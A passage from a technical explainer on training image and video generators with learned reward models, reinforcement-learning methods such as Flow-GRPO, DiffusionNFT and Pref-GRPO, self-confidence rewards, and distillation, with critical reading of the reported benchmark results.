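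The Qwen annotators also followed different instructions for the two formats. Those who gave scores rated quality and fidelity, while those who made choices had to prioritize the match to the prompt, then structural errors, then texture and beauty. Training on the second dataset therefore favored somewhat different qualities, which alone could explain the less attractive pictures.

The Qwen team's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its reinforcement learning method, which subtracts the average score of the pictures made for the same prompt and so removes any information about their overall quality. Absolute scores could still help by training the judge better, or by making the score gaps between pictures in a group more sensible. Settling this would require giving the same annotators the same instructions and equal time in both formats, training a generator on each set of labels,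 and having other people compare the results blind.

### Why video needs several scores

A video clip can look good but barely move, or move convincingly but ignore the prompt, so a single overall vote doesn't show which quality the annotator cared about. For VideoReward, Liu and colleagues used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts. Annotators made 182,000 comparisons, judging visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt separately in each one.

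Liu and colleagues also had to keep the three scores separate inside the network. In an earlier design, the model computed every score from one summary of the clip and prompt, so changing the prompt could change a clip's visual quality score. They call this context leakage. In this type of language model, each position can draw only on what came before it, so they placed the markers for visual and motion quality after the clip but before the prompt, where the prompt cannot affect them. The marker for prompt match comes at the end.

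Separate scores make the trade-offs visible. In one experiment, the team used a version of the reward model to steer clips during generation. When they steered for appearance and motion alone, the clips beat unsteered ones on those two scores 86% and 93% of the time, but on prompt match only 27% of the time. Steering for prompt match alone raised the prompt-match win rate to 70%, but the clips then won on motion slightly less than half the time. These win rates come from VideoReward's own scores, so they are a more reliable measure of those scores than of what viewers would think.

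*Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its video generator, divides the work among three reward models:

- The foundational model covers the match to the prompt and whether objects keep a stable structure. It is a vision-language model.
- The motion model is meant to reduce artefacts and make movement larger and more vivid.
- The aesthetic model scores keyframes, single images taken from the clip, on the view that a video's beauty lies mainly in these.

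Annotators picked the best and worst clip on one of these aspects at a time, and the best clip had to be no worse on the other aspects. This prevents the motion model from learning that blur is good because the liveliest clips happened to be blurred. But it also means the labels don't show how much blur people would accept for livelier movement, so the developers set that trade-off themselves when they add up the scores.

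Scoring motion may require a different type of network. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for motion from the first layers of a video generator. It processes the whole clip instead of sampled frames, and it can score a clip that is still mostly noise, when the movement takes shape. Its accuracy on motion was 85.5%, compared with 78.8% for VideoReward's motion score. The test favoured it somewhat, because it had trained on the same kind of portrait clips and the team had dropped clips that annotators rated as partly satisfactory.

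Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, object to reducing a clip to one number, because people's standards interact and a single score discards the trade-offs. Their reward model predicts a probability distribution over several scores. They first trained a scorer on clips whose four annotators nearly agreed, then used it to replace the ratings of the other clips. However, the target for each clip is still one fixed set of scores, so much of the disagreement among annotators is lost before the reward model starts learning.

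Video reward models can also go out of date quickly. VideoScore, an earlier model, picked the preferred clip 72% of the time on two-second clips from older generators, but 50% of the time, no better than chance, on clips from newer ones. VideoReward, which was trained on newer clips, scored 73% on the old set and 74% on the new. ByteDance has people label clips from different stages of its generator's development, and alternates between improving the generator and improving the reward models over several rounds.

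## Training a generator against a learned score

A reward model gives a picture a numerical score, and training uses that score to make small changes to the generator's billions of weights. This is difficult because the generator runs its network dozens of times to produce a picture, but the reward model scores only the finished picture. Training methods differ mainly in how they connect the score to those runs, and therefore in what they require of the reward model and the generator.

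### Gradients, probabilities and pairs

The most direct method uses the gradient of the reward model's score to update the generator. Because the reward model is a neural network, we can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, and from that how the generator's weights should change. ReFL, introduced with ImageReward in 2023, and DRaFT, from the same year, both do this. The feedback is detailed, but the calculation needs a lot of memory, and it doesn't work with scorers that lack a usable gradient, such as a program that counts boxes.

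DDPO, also from 2023, needs only the score's value. It treats each generation step as a random move with a known probability, and makes the moves that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. This is a policy gradient method, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that picks the moves. Diffusion-DPO, from 2024, doesn't use a score. It trains on recorded choices between two pictures, and lowers the generator's denoising error on the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. The pairs usually exist before training starts, so they may not include the generator's current mistakes.

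In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training that compares several outputs for the same prompt. DiffusionNFT, also from 2025, compares a group of outputs too but, unlike them, doesn't need the probability of each sampling step.

| Method | Needed from the judge | Needed from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT | A score with a gradient | Memory to trace the gradient back through generation steps |
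| DDPO | Any score | Random steps with known probabilities |
| Diffusion-DPO | Recorded choices, no score | Its denoising error on both pictures |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Any score, for a whole group | Random steps with known probabilities |
| DiffusionNFT | Any score, for a whole group | Finished pictures |

### Flow-GRPO

As in the red-bicycle example, Flow-GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each picture's score R. It then divides by the standard deviation to get the picture's advantage:

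A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is about 0.224. The advantages are therefore about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

To make the better pictures more likely, training needs a probability to raise, and an ordinary flow-matching generator doesn't supply one. Given the same static and prompt, it always produces the same picture. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues solve this by making every step slightly random. At time t the network predicts a velocity v, which also implies an estimate of the static still mixed into x, namely ẑ = x − t·v. A step of length h then becomes

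x_new = x + h · (v − σ²·ẑ / (2(1 − t))) + σ√h · n

where n is fresh static and σ sets how much randomness to add. The term with ẑ removes some of the old static and the last term puts new static in. The two amounts balance, so in theory the half-finished pictures at each time t have the same distribution as before.

Each step is now a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network sets, and its probability is easy to compute. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that made the picture. Training then raises

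J = E[ min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL ]

averaged over the pictures and their steps. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1 and A is 1.34, the first term stops growing once a step has become 1.1 times as likely, so one batch of pictures can't justify a large change. KL measures how far the step probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With these bell curves, KL is just the squared difference between the two models' velocities, multiplied by a known factor.

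Generating the groups of pictures takes most of the time, so training used only 10 steps per picture, while testing kept the usual 40. The 10-step pictures were rougher but still good enough to rank.

Flow-GRPO's best-known gains, in counting and spelling, came from checkable scores. Training on a learned score gives more mixed results. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) reports that after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.50, and its ImageReward score, which was not used in training, rose from 0.84 to 1.26. But its GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.54, so the model had become worse at drawing the requested objects. When Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of PickScore training, the quality measures did not fall, but the pictures lost their variety.

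Another weakness is that every step gets the same advantage. If a picture has a superb layout and a botched hand, the early steps that set the layout get the same advantage as the late ones that drew the hand. A survey of the follow-up work by Liu and colleagues describes several remedies. DenseGRPO uses x + (1 − t)·v as an estimate of the finished picture, scores the estimate before and after each step, and credits the step with the difference. This raised PickScore to 23.1, compared with 22.5 for the ordinary version. BranchGRPO lets several pictures share their early steps and then split, so that any difference in score must come from the steps after the split. It cut training time by 55% compared with DanceGRPO.

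### Near-ties and win rates

Now suppose the four scores are 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804. The standard deviation is about 0.0011, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training pushes as hard as before, although few judges could get differences of a thousandth right. If the order is random, the pushes should largely cancel out over many prompts, but a slight, consistent bias, such as higher scores for darker pictures, will not. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that bias whenever the real differences are small.

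*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and replaces the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The team trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with groups of eight pictures, then tested it on the 600 new prompts of UniGenBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each picture against one to five specific requirements. The table gives the results on UniGenBench and GenEval, in per cent.

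| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares pairs (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The improvement was substantial, and largest on hard tasks. Training with Pref-GRPO instead of UnifiedReward scores raised the score for text in pictures from 34.4 to 47.1 and the score for logical reasoning from 32.1 to 44.1. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators on only 83% of a sample of 400 requirements, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

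Wang and colleagues' explanation is only partly convincing. They argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, but dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in spread. Four pictures in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the near-tie gets the same push as before.

Converting scores into win rates changes the spacing between the pictures' advantages. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.65 from raw scores. With win rates, the top picture in a strict ranking gets 1.53. This limits the influence of outlier scores, and may be why converting UnifiedReward's scores reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark pictures. The conversion added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and the other 5.1 points came with a different judge that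 compared pictures in pairs. Most of the gain therefore probably came from ordering the pictures more accurately.

Comparing all pairs takes longer, since eight pictures make 28 pairs. On the team's hardware, judging groups of eight took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and judging groups of 16 took 22 seconds instead of 5. The method also tolerates some wrong verdicts. When the team reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score dropped by only 1.5 points.

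### DiffusionNFT

Flow-GRPO takes extra steps to give a generator probabilities that it doesn't naturally have. DiffusionNFT returns to the flow-matching loss, with its true velocity y − z, but y is now a finished picture made by the generator. On its own, this loss would only train the generator to keep making the pictures it already makes, so DiffusionNFT uses the score to determine which pictures the prediction should move toward and which it should move away from.

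Xu and colleagues set out the formulas. The advantage first becomes a weight between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + clip(A, −m, m) / (2m)

With m = 2, the four pictures from the first example get weights of about 0.16, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.84. The method then forms two mixtures of the current prediction v and the prediction v_old of the version that made the pictures:

v⁺ = (1 − b)·v_old + b·v
v⁻ = (1 + b)·v_old − b·v

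Whichever way v has moved from v_old, v⁺ moves the same way and v⁻ moves equally far in the opposite direction. The constant b sets how far. The loss is

L = E[ r·‖v⁺ − (y − z)‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − (y − z)‖² ]

For a good picture, r is near 1, so the first term dominates and v has to approach y − z. For a bad picture, the second term dominates and v⁻ has to approach y − z, which moves v in the opposite direction.

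For a single picture, the loss is lowest when v equals v_old + ((2r − 1)/b) · ((y − z) − v_old). For example, suppose b is 1 and, at one pixel, the old prediction was 1.0 and the true velocity, y − z, is 1.4. If r is 0.75, the best new prediction is 1.2, halfway to the true velocity. If r is 0.5, an average picture, it stays at 1.0, and if r is 0.25, it is 0.8.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that DiffusionNFT's loss amounts to a pull or push of strength 2r − 1 plus an anchor that holds v near v_old. It also explains why DiffusionNFT may learn from less noisy information than Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO reinforces each random step of a good picture, including the noise added at that step, while DiffusionNFT always aims at the finished picture. DiffusionNFT also needs no record of the steps, so any sampler can produce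 the pictures, including a fast one with no randomness.

Choi and colleagues trained a small video generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, with several methods, including their own variant, RVM, in which developers choose the weights and the anchor separately. Their comparison also requires a word on guidance, a common trick for making pictures follow the prompt. The generator runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

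v_guided = v_without + s · (v_with − v_without)

If the two predictions for a pixel are 1.0 and 1.2 and s is 5, the guided velocity is 2.0. Guidance needs no training, but it doubles the number of network runs. The table shows the overall score and the amount of motion in the clips, both measured by VBench, an automatic test of video quality and prompt match.

| Generator | VBench overall | Movement |
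|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 76.0 | 54.2 |
| Original, with guidance | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| DanceGRPO (figures from another paper) | 79.5 | 58.3 |
| DiffusionNFT | 83.0 | 63.9 |
| RVM | 84.1 | 75.0 |

DiffusionNFT easily beats the two older methods here, though the comparison comes from a team with a competing method to promote, and the DanceGRPO figures come from a study with a different set-up. RVM's lead over DiffusionNFT is small, and on a second video generator the two were about level, at 86.3 and 86.2. DiffusionNFT without guidance does about as well as the original model with guidance. On this test, then, the original model could already achieve most of the gain from reward training by using guidance, which takes twice the computation per step.

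The choice of score mattered more than the choice between the newer methods. Training RVM on VideoReward's three scores alone cut the movement measure from 54.2 to 2.8, which means the clips were nearly still. Replacing the visual quality score with HPSv3 raised it only to 5.6. Adding a reward computed from the measured motion of pixels between frames raised it to 75.0. VBench measures movement in much the same way, so adding this reward came close to training the model on the benchmark's own measure.

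The newer approach also uses less compute. For a batch of 256 clips, RVM needed an estimated 5.8 hours of GPU time, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO, because it used fewer network runs to make the clips and trained on them at fewer noise levels.

### The full-scale run at Qwen

Most of these experiments train only a small set of weights added to an openly available model, but Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0, with one version for generating images and another for editing them. They describe both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT as foundations. They generated their training images with a deterministic 40-step sampler, which suggests that their update is closer to DiffusionNFT's than to Flow-GRPO's.

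Image generation uses several rewards. The first judge scores only how well the picture matches the prompt. It checks objects and their number, then attributes, then positions, then actions, and a picture that fails on objects gets a low score whatever else it gets right. An aesthetic judge scores composition, light and texture. For portraits, a third judge scores faces, skin and hair, and checks for faults such as the wrong number of fingers. For editing, one judge scores whether the requested change was made, and a specialised face model compares the person before and after, because the vision-language model missed subtle changes of identity.

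The team computes an advantage for each reward separately, then adds them using weights that depend on the kind of prompt. The portrait judge gets more weight for portraits, and the match to the prompt gets more weight for posters with lettering. Separate normalisation keeps a judge with a wide range of scores from dominating the total, but it also means the near-tie problem can arise in each reward. If all the pictures match the prompt equally well, trivial differences in that score still get that reward's full weight.

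Prompt filtering offers some protection. Before training, the team has the base model make a group of pictures for each candidate prompt, and keeps only the prompts where the best and worst combined scores differ by more than a threshold. A prompt with scores from 0.801 to 0.804 would be dropped. The team's stated aim is efficiency, since the generator learns little from prompts whose pictures all score equally well or equally badly. But the filter runs only once, and scores that were well spread at the start can bunch together as the generator improves.

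The team tried three ways of using guidance:

- With guidance both in making the pictures and in the training loss, training became unstable and the pictures eventually fell apart.
- With no guidance at all, scores rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its command of styles and the faces of celebrities.
- With guidance only in making the pictures, training stayed stable and the model kept its knowledge.

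In the middle case, the training score gave no sign of the loss, which shows the risk of relying on it. Xu and colleagues think the model needs guidance to express what it learned in pre-training. If so, the judges would be scoring poorer pictures without guidance, and training could not reinforce knowledge that never appeared in those pictures.

Learning from all 40 steps made the pictures worse within a few rounds, so the team used a subset of mostly early steps, where x is still mainly noise and the layout is forming.

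In a public voting arena, the final model's rating rose 78 points to 1193 for image generation and 93 points to 1349 for editing. On the usual Elo scale, the new version would win about 61% of votes against the old one for generation and 63% for editing. Image generation ratings rose in all eight categories, most of all in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91). The overall score also rose from 55.2 to 57.8 on the team's own benchmark, which uses a model trained on artists' labels to score the images.

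These are respectable gains, judged by real voters who had no part in the training. But they can be credited only to the procedure as a whole, because a final distillation stage merged the two specialist versions and the team gives no arena rating for the model before that stage.

### Training without an outside judge

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a generator can already do, it might need much less outside information. Two groups have tested an extreme version of this idea by using the generator's own measured confidence as the reward.

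Kim and Cho's method is called SOLACE, and also appears under the name ARC. For each prompt the generator makes 16 pictures. The program adds fresh static to each finished picture, has the network estimate that static, and gives a higher reward the smaller the error:

reward = −log(mean squared error)

The estimate of the static is y − v, so the error is the same squared error as in the flow-matching loss, but measured on the generator's own picture. A picture scores well if the network can denoise it with little error given the prompt. An initial check showed that the score tracks quality to some extent. Pictures made with guidance scored higher than those made without, and 20 steps gave higher scores than 10.

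With this reward and no human labels, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.65 to 0.71 on GenEval and from 0.61 to 0.67 on text accuracy. A version with more than three times as many weights scores 0.71 and 0.68. In a study, 40 participants also favoured the trained model for realism and match to the prompt. The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where text accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.65 and GenEval stayed at 0.66.

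*IRIS* (Chen, Ban et al., 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about confidence. It used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that builds its output one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every option, and it is confident if a few options have nearly all the probability. Rewarding confidence has helped language models with mathematics, but it made Janus-Pro's pictures plain and uniform. Rewarding uncertainty made them richer and raised the smaller Janus-Pro's scores by 9.1% on GenEval, 13.3% on a test of combined attributes and 28.8% on a test of world knowledge. The larger version gained only 1.3%, 1.8% and 6.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues reported the best of several saved versions, chosen by its results on the same tests. Janus-Pro also writes a description before it draws, and the reward applied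 to those words too, so some of the benefit may come from more varied descriptions.

The results of SOLACE and IRIS conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers measure different kinds of confidence. SOLACE measures how well the network can denoise a finished image. IRIS measures how many continuations the model found plausible during generation. A blank sky leaves fewer plausible next tokens than a detailed meadow, so it makes sense that confidence as IRIS measures it favours blank skies.

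SOLACE has the same weakness in a milder form, since static is easiest to pick out against a plain background. When Kim and Cho trained on more than the last 60% of the generation steps, or made the pictures without guidance, the confidence score rose sharply and the pictures lost their texture. The KL penalty alone didn't prevent this. Rewarding uncertainty must also fail if training pushes it far enough, because a model that finds every token equally likely produces noise. Each signal seems to track quality only over a limited range, and that range depends on the model. Nobody has yet tried both rewards on both kinds of generator, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the reward and how much from the model.

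Both experiments support the view that generators have abilities they don't normally use. Researchers supplied the prompts and chose the settings, but the model received no outside judgments about which pictures were better. A variant of SOLACE gives clearer evidence because a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, so every judgment relied on what the model had learned in pre-training. The generator's GenEval score still rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

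SOLACE raised GenEval only to 0.71, while Flow-GRPO with an object detector reached 0.95 on the same generator. SOLACE raised the average PickScore only from 22.34 to 22.41, while training on PickScore itself reached 23.50. A generator's confidence apparently holds some information about whether a picture fits its prompt, but very little about which of two fitting pictures people would prefer. The two kinds of reward can also work together. When Kim and Cho applied SOLACE to the model trained on PickScore, GenEval recovered from 0.54 to 0.77, higher than SOLACE achieved alone, though PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73.

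Even a good outside score can rate only the pictures that the generator produces. If every picture in a group fails equally, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt, so learning has to begin with occasional successes. The generator can still move past its initial limits, because each update changes what it tends to produce. Pictures that were once rare can become common enough for the next round of training to build on.

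## Distillation: learning from other models

A reward model gives a generator one number per picture. Another model can supply far more, such as a finished picture to imitate, a better caption, or a velocity for every pixel at every step. Distillation trains a student model on this kind of information from a teacher, and researchers use the word for four rather different jobs:

| Aim | Usual teacher | What the teacher supplies |
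|---|---|---|
| Fewer generation steps | The same generator at its usual number of steps | Velocities or pictures to match |
| New skills or a better look | A stronger model, often a closed one | Finished pictures |
| A closer fit to the prompt | A vision-language model | Captions, or answers to questions about a picture |
| One model with several skills | Specialist versions of the same generator | Velocities along the student's own path |

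### Cutting the number of steps

A generator's path from static to picture bends, but a few-step student has to predict a single velocity for a long stretch of it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, describe a simple way to train one, starting from a copy of the teacher:

1. The student receives x at time t and predicts one velocity v for a whole step of length h.
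2. The program picks a random point along that step, x + a·h·v, with a between 0 and 1.
3. The teacher predicts its own velocity at that point, for time t + a·h.
4. Training moves v towards the teacher's velocity. The student then takes its step, and the process repeats from where it lands.

Suppose the student predicts 1.0 for a pixel, while the teacher predicts 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 at three points along the step. Training moves the student's prediction towards about 1.3, so that its single step takes the pixel roughly where the teacher's small steps would have.

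This worked quickly for Qwen-Image, but the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B improved, got worse and then recovered during training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wan2.1's paths bend more, so the teacher's velocities within one step pull the student in conflicting directions. To address this, they added a small network, used only in training, that predicts how the velocity varies within the step. They also pushed the student away from a deliberately weaker prediction by the same teacher. With both changes, a 4-step version of FLUX.1-dev scored higher than its 50-step teacher on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts.

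Two older approaches are more common. One is consistency training, in which the teacher takes a short step from x to x′, the student predicts the finished picture from each, and training makes the two predictions agree. At the end of the path, x is already the finished picture, so correct predictions spread back from there towards the static.

Distribution matching trains the student using its own pictures instead of having it follow the teacher's path. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) describes how the program adds fresh noise to a picture the student made and runs two networks on the result. One is the teacher, and the other keeps training on the student's latest pictures. The difference between their predictions points towards pictures that the teacher makes more often than the student does, and training moves the student in that direction.

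*Z-Image* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, describes using distribution matching to cut the number of network runs per picture from about 100 to 8. The standard version lost fine detail and shifted the colours, so the team modified it and then added reinforcement learning. They judged that the student's pictures often looked better than the teacher's, but this can't be credited to distillation alone because the training also used a reward.

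The approach also tends to reduce variety. Suppose half of the teacher's pink cars face left and half face right, but all of the student's face left. Distribution matching minimises the average of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the student's pictures, which here is ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69. The reverse measure, averaged over the teacher's pictures, would be infinite, because the student never produces a right-facing car. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out that training evaluates only the student's pictures, so the student gets no signal to restore the kinds that have disappeared.

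*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage by drawing 256 pictures per prompt from five few-step students and their teachers, and estimating how good the best of k pictures would be. If one picture succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For example, a teacher might succeed 40% of the time on each of two prompts, while its student always succeeds on one and never on the other. The student's average success rate is 50% however many pictures are drawn, while the teacher's rises from 40% with one picture per prompt to 87% with four.

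The real models behaved much like this. Every student beat its teacher when each made one picture per prompt, but the teacher overtook it in 16 of 20 comparisons as the number of pictures per prompt grew. The only student that stayed ahead on all four tests was trained with a consistency method. In a controlled comparison with the same FLUX teacher, distribution matching again reduced variety, while a consistency-style method preserved it. Losing variety may be acceptable to someone who wants one picture quickly, but it is worse for someone who browses a batch and for any later reinforcement learning, which needs differences within a group to learn from.

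### Copying a stronger model's pictures

To copy a stronger model, developers collect prompts, have that model generate images from them, and fine-tune the student model on the results using the student's usual loss. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts, some from random combinations of objects, backgrounds and styles and others from real photographs. GPT-4o supplied 45,000 generation examples and 46,000 editing examples. The student was Janus-Pro, the autoregressive generator from the IRIS experiment.

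Six hours of training on eight GPUs raised Janus-Pro's GenEval score from 0.76 to 0.80 and its DPG-Bench score from 84.1 to 85.7. With some changes to its input, it also learned to edit pictures. It scored 3.26 on an editing test where a model trained on 1.2 million examples scored 3.17. In 52 comparisons with the original model's pictures, a single human judge preferred the new ones 52% of the time and the old ones 21%.

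Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-4o*, argue for training image generators on GPT-4o's pictures where photographs are scarce or cluttered, even though real photographs still have better texture and lighting. They had GPT-4o draw things like a train made of playing cards, or exactly eight red apples, and combine people and objects from several reference pictures. They then fine-tuned Bagel, an openly available generator, on about 180,000 of these examples.

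| Test | Bagel | After training (Echo-4o) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GenEval++ (harder prompts) | 0.371 | 0.679 | 0.739 |
| Imagine-Bench (fantasy, out of 10) | 6.20 | 7.80 | 8.56 |
| OmniContext (several reference pictures, out of 10) | 5.55 | 8.09 | 8.75 |

The gains on the last three tests are large, although GPT models did the scoring and may overrate pictures in GPT-4o's style. The choice of examples mattered a lot. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Bagel on ShareGPT-4o-Image instead, GenEval rose only to 0.838, though that dataset is also about half the size.

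The student beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on GenEval, possibly in part because the team rewrote captions to match GPT-4o's mistakes. For example, if the prompt asked for four watches and GPT-4o drew three, the team changed the caption to three, which made the image a correct training example. The training prompts also combined colours, counts and positions much as GenEval's do, so some of the lead may come from that similarity. On GenEval++'s plain counting prompts, the student did no better than before, scoring 0.575 compared with 0.600.

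These tests mostly measure whether a picture contains the right things, so they would miss the best-known inherited fault, an artificial texture. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how even a small fraction of AI-made pictures in the training data made a generator's output look "plastic" or "greasy", so its developers built a detector to remove such pictures. The Z-Image team also filters them out and warns that copying closed models could cause errors to accumulate and make pictures more alike, but it used specialist models to produce examples for its editing version. *LPM* (2026), which describes a video restoration system, still excludes AI-made pictures because they could bias the model towards synthetic textures.

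*MONET* (2026), by contrast, describes a dataset that deliberately includes filtered pictures from three openly licensed generators, and reports that moderate amounts of these pictures improve the match between picture and text. The two findings are compatible, since a picture can match its caption and still show people with waxy skin.

Lack of variety is a problem here too. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures from different generators and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was 73.0% after training on real photographs, 45.5% after training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and only 9.9% after training on pictures from a much newer Qwen model. That last classifier scored 97.9% on other Qwen pictures, so it had learned its examples well, but they were too alike to represent the real world. A generator trained on such pictures risks learning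 the same narrow range.

### Learning from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can teach an image generator without producing images itself, most commonly by captioning the training pictures. This stretches the usual meaning of distillation. Z-Image found that captions had to include the text in a picture for the generator to learn to spell. Its captioner therefore transcribes all the text in the original language before writing the caption. It produces long, medium and short captions, lists of tags, and imitations of the incomplete prompts that users type. It also receives the picture's metadata, which helps it name landmarks and public figures correctly. The generator can then learn what West Lake looks like from pictures whose original captions never named it. The generator will also learn any consistent mistake the captioner makes, so a captioner that often counts seven herons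 as six makes the generator worse at counting.

Dual-Process Distillation uses feedback on the generator's own pictures instead. Suppose the prompt is "a pen in a cup of water". The pen should look bent at the surface, but many generators draw it straight. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes a question with a known answer, such as "Does the pen look bent where it enters the water?" The answer should be yes.
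2. The generator makes a picture. The program adds some static to it, and the generator estimates the finished picture in one run, as x + (1 − t)·v.
3. A frozen vision-language model receives the estimate and the question. The loss is −ln of the probability it gives to "yes".
4. The program traces the gradient back through the vision-language model to the pixels, and from there to a small set of weights added to the generator.

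As in ReFL, the gradient contains much more information than a score. The method can help even when a longer prompt describes the bent pen and the generator still draws it straight.

Training takes at most three minutes on one GPU, but each combination of prompt and question needs its own added weights. The generator therefore learns to draw this pen correctly, not how refraction works in general. The vision-language model also acts as the judge, so if it can't trace a path through a maze, it will train the generator badly on mazes.

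### Merging specialists

To merge the Qwen team's generation and editing specialists, Xu and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student practises on its own outputs.

The student starts as the base model, from before reinforcement learning. It receives a prompt and generates a picture, and the program saves x at every step. If the task was generation, the generation specialist acts as teacher, and if it was editing, the editing specialist does. At each saved x, the teacher predicts the velocity it would have used, and training moves the student's prediction towards it:

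L = E[ Σₙ ‖v_student(xₙ, tₙ, c) − v_teacher(xₙ, tₙ, c)‖² ]

The sum runs over the steps of the student's path. The next round uses the updated student, which takes a slightly different path.

Practising on its own path matters because the student's errors add up. Suppose a pixel is at 0.3 on the teacher's path, but a small early mistake has left the student at 0.5. Training only on the teacher's paths might never show the student what to do from 0.5. *Any-OPD* (2026) gives this as the main reason for the method. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* applies the same idea to video. During training, its student makes each frame from its own earlier frames, so it has to cope with any mistakes in them.

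The Qwen teachers use guidance and the student doesn't, so the student also learns to imitate guided predictions without the second network run that guidance requires. Xu and colleagues compared the student with a single model trained on both sets of rewards at once. They judged the student's pictures sharper and more faithful to the prompt, but they support this only with selected examples and report no count of human votes.

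The method requires a teacher that can process the student's half-finished pictures, and *Any-OPD* notes that earlier versions break down when the two models compress pictures into different codes. *DreOPD* (2026) adds that a student with several teachers tends to end up somewhere between them. Specialist teachers may not be necessary, since *Self-OPD* (2026) reports that a version using rewards instead of a teacher matches or beats the usual teacher-based version on spelling, composition and human preference.

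### Where the judgment comes from

In a narrow sense, distillation needs neither a checker nor human votes, because a program can calculate exactly how far the student's output is from the teacher's. But this difference, called the loss, measures only resemblance, so a student that perfectly copied a terrible teacher would have a loss of zero.

Someone therefore has to decide what is worth copying. Developers choose GPT-4o as a teacher because its pictures get high ratings from people and high scores on benchmarks. The two Qwen teachers learned from reward models trained on human scores. Ye and colleagues decided which kinds of picture Bagel needed and corrected the captions that didn't fit.

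*CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distills a judge for edited pictures and checks the teacher's scores against human judgment during the process. The teacher, Gemini 3.0 Flash, writes a checklist for each edit, such as whether an unwanted comment is gone and everything else is unchanged, then marks every item and gives scores from 0 to 9. The team keeps the largest set of pictures that these scores rank in the same order as human annotators did. The human rankings are the only outside standard for deciding which of Gemini's scores to discard. A version of the judge that receives the checklist then teaches a version that doesn't, so the finished judge can score a picture immediately. It agreed with the preferred choice 72.3% of the time on one benchmark.

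Distillation makes human judgment much cheaper to reuse. Other teams could train on GPT-4o's images and benefit from whatever human feedback went into the model, paying only for the images.

### When a student can beat its teacher

A student model can do better than its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random errors. *Distillation of Discrete Diffusion by Exact Conditional Distribution Matching* (2025) proves a version of this for generators that work with discrete tokens. If the right value is 0.8 and the teacher predicts 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half, a student that learns the average learns 0.8. Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction, so if the teacher instead predicts 1.0 half the time and 1.2 the other half, the student learns 1.1.

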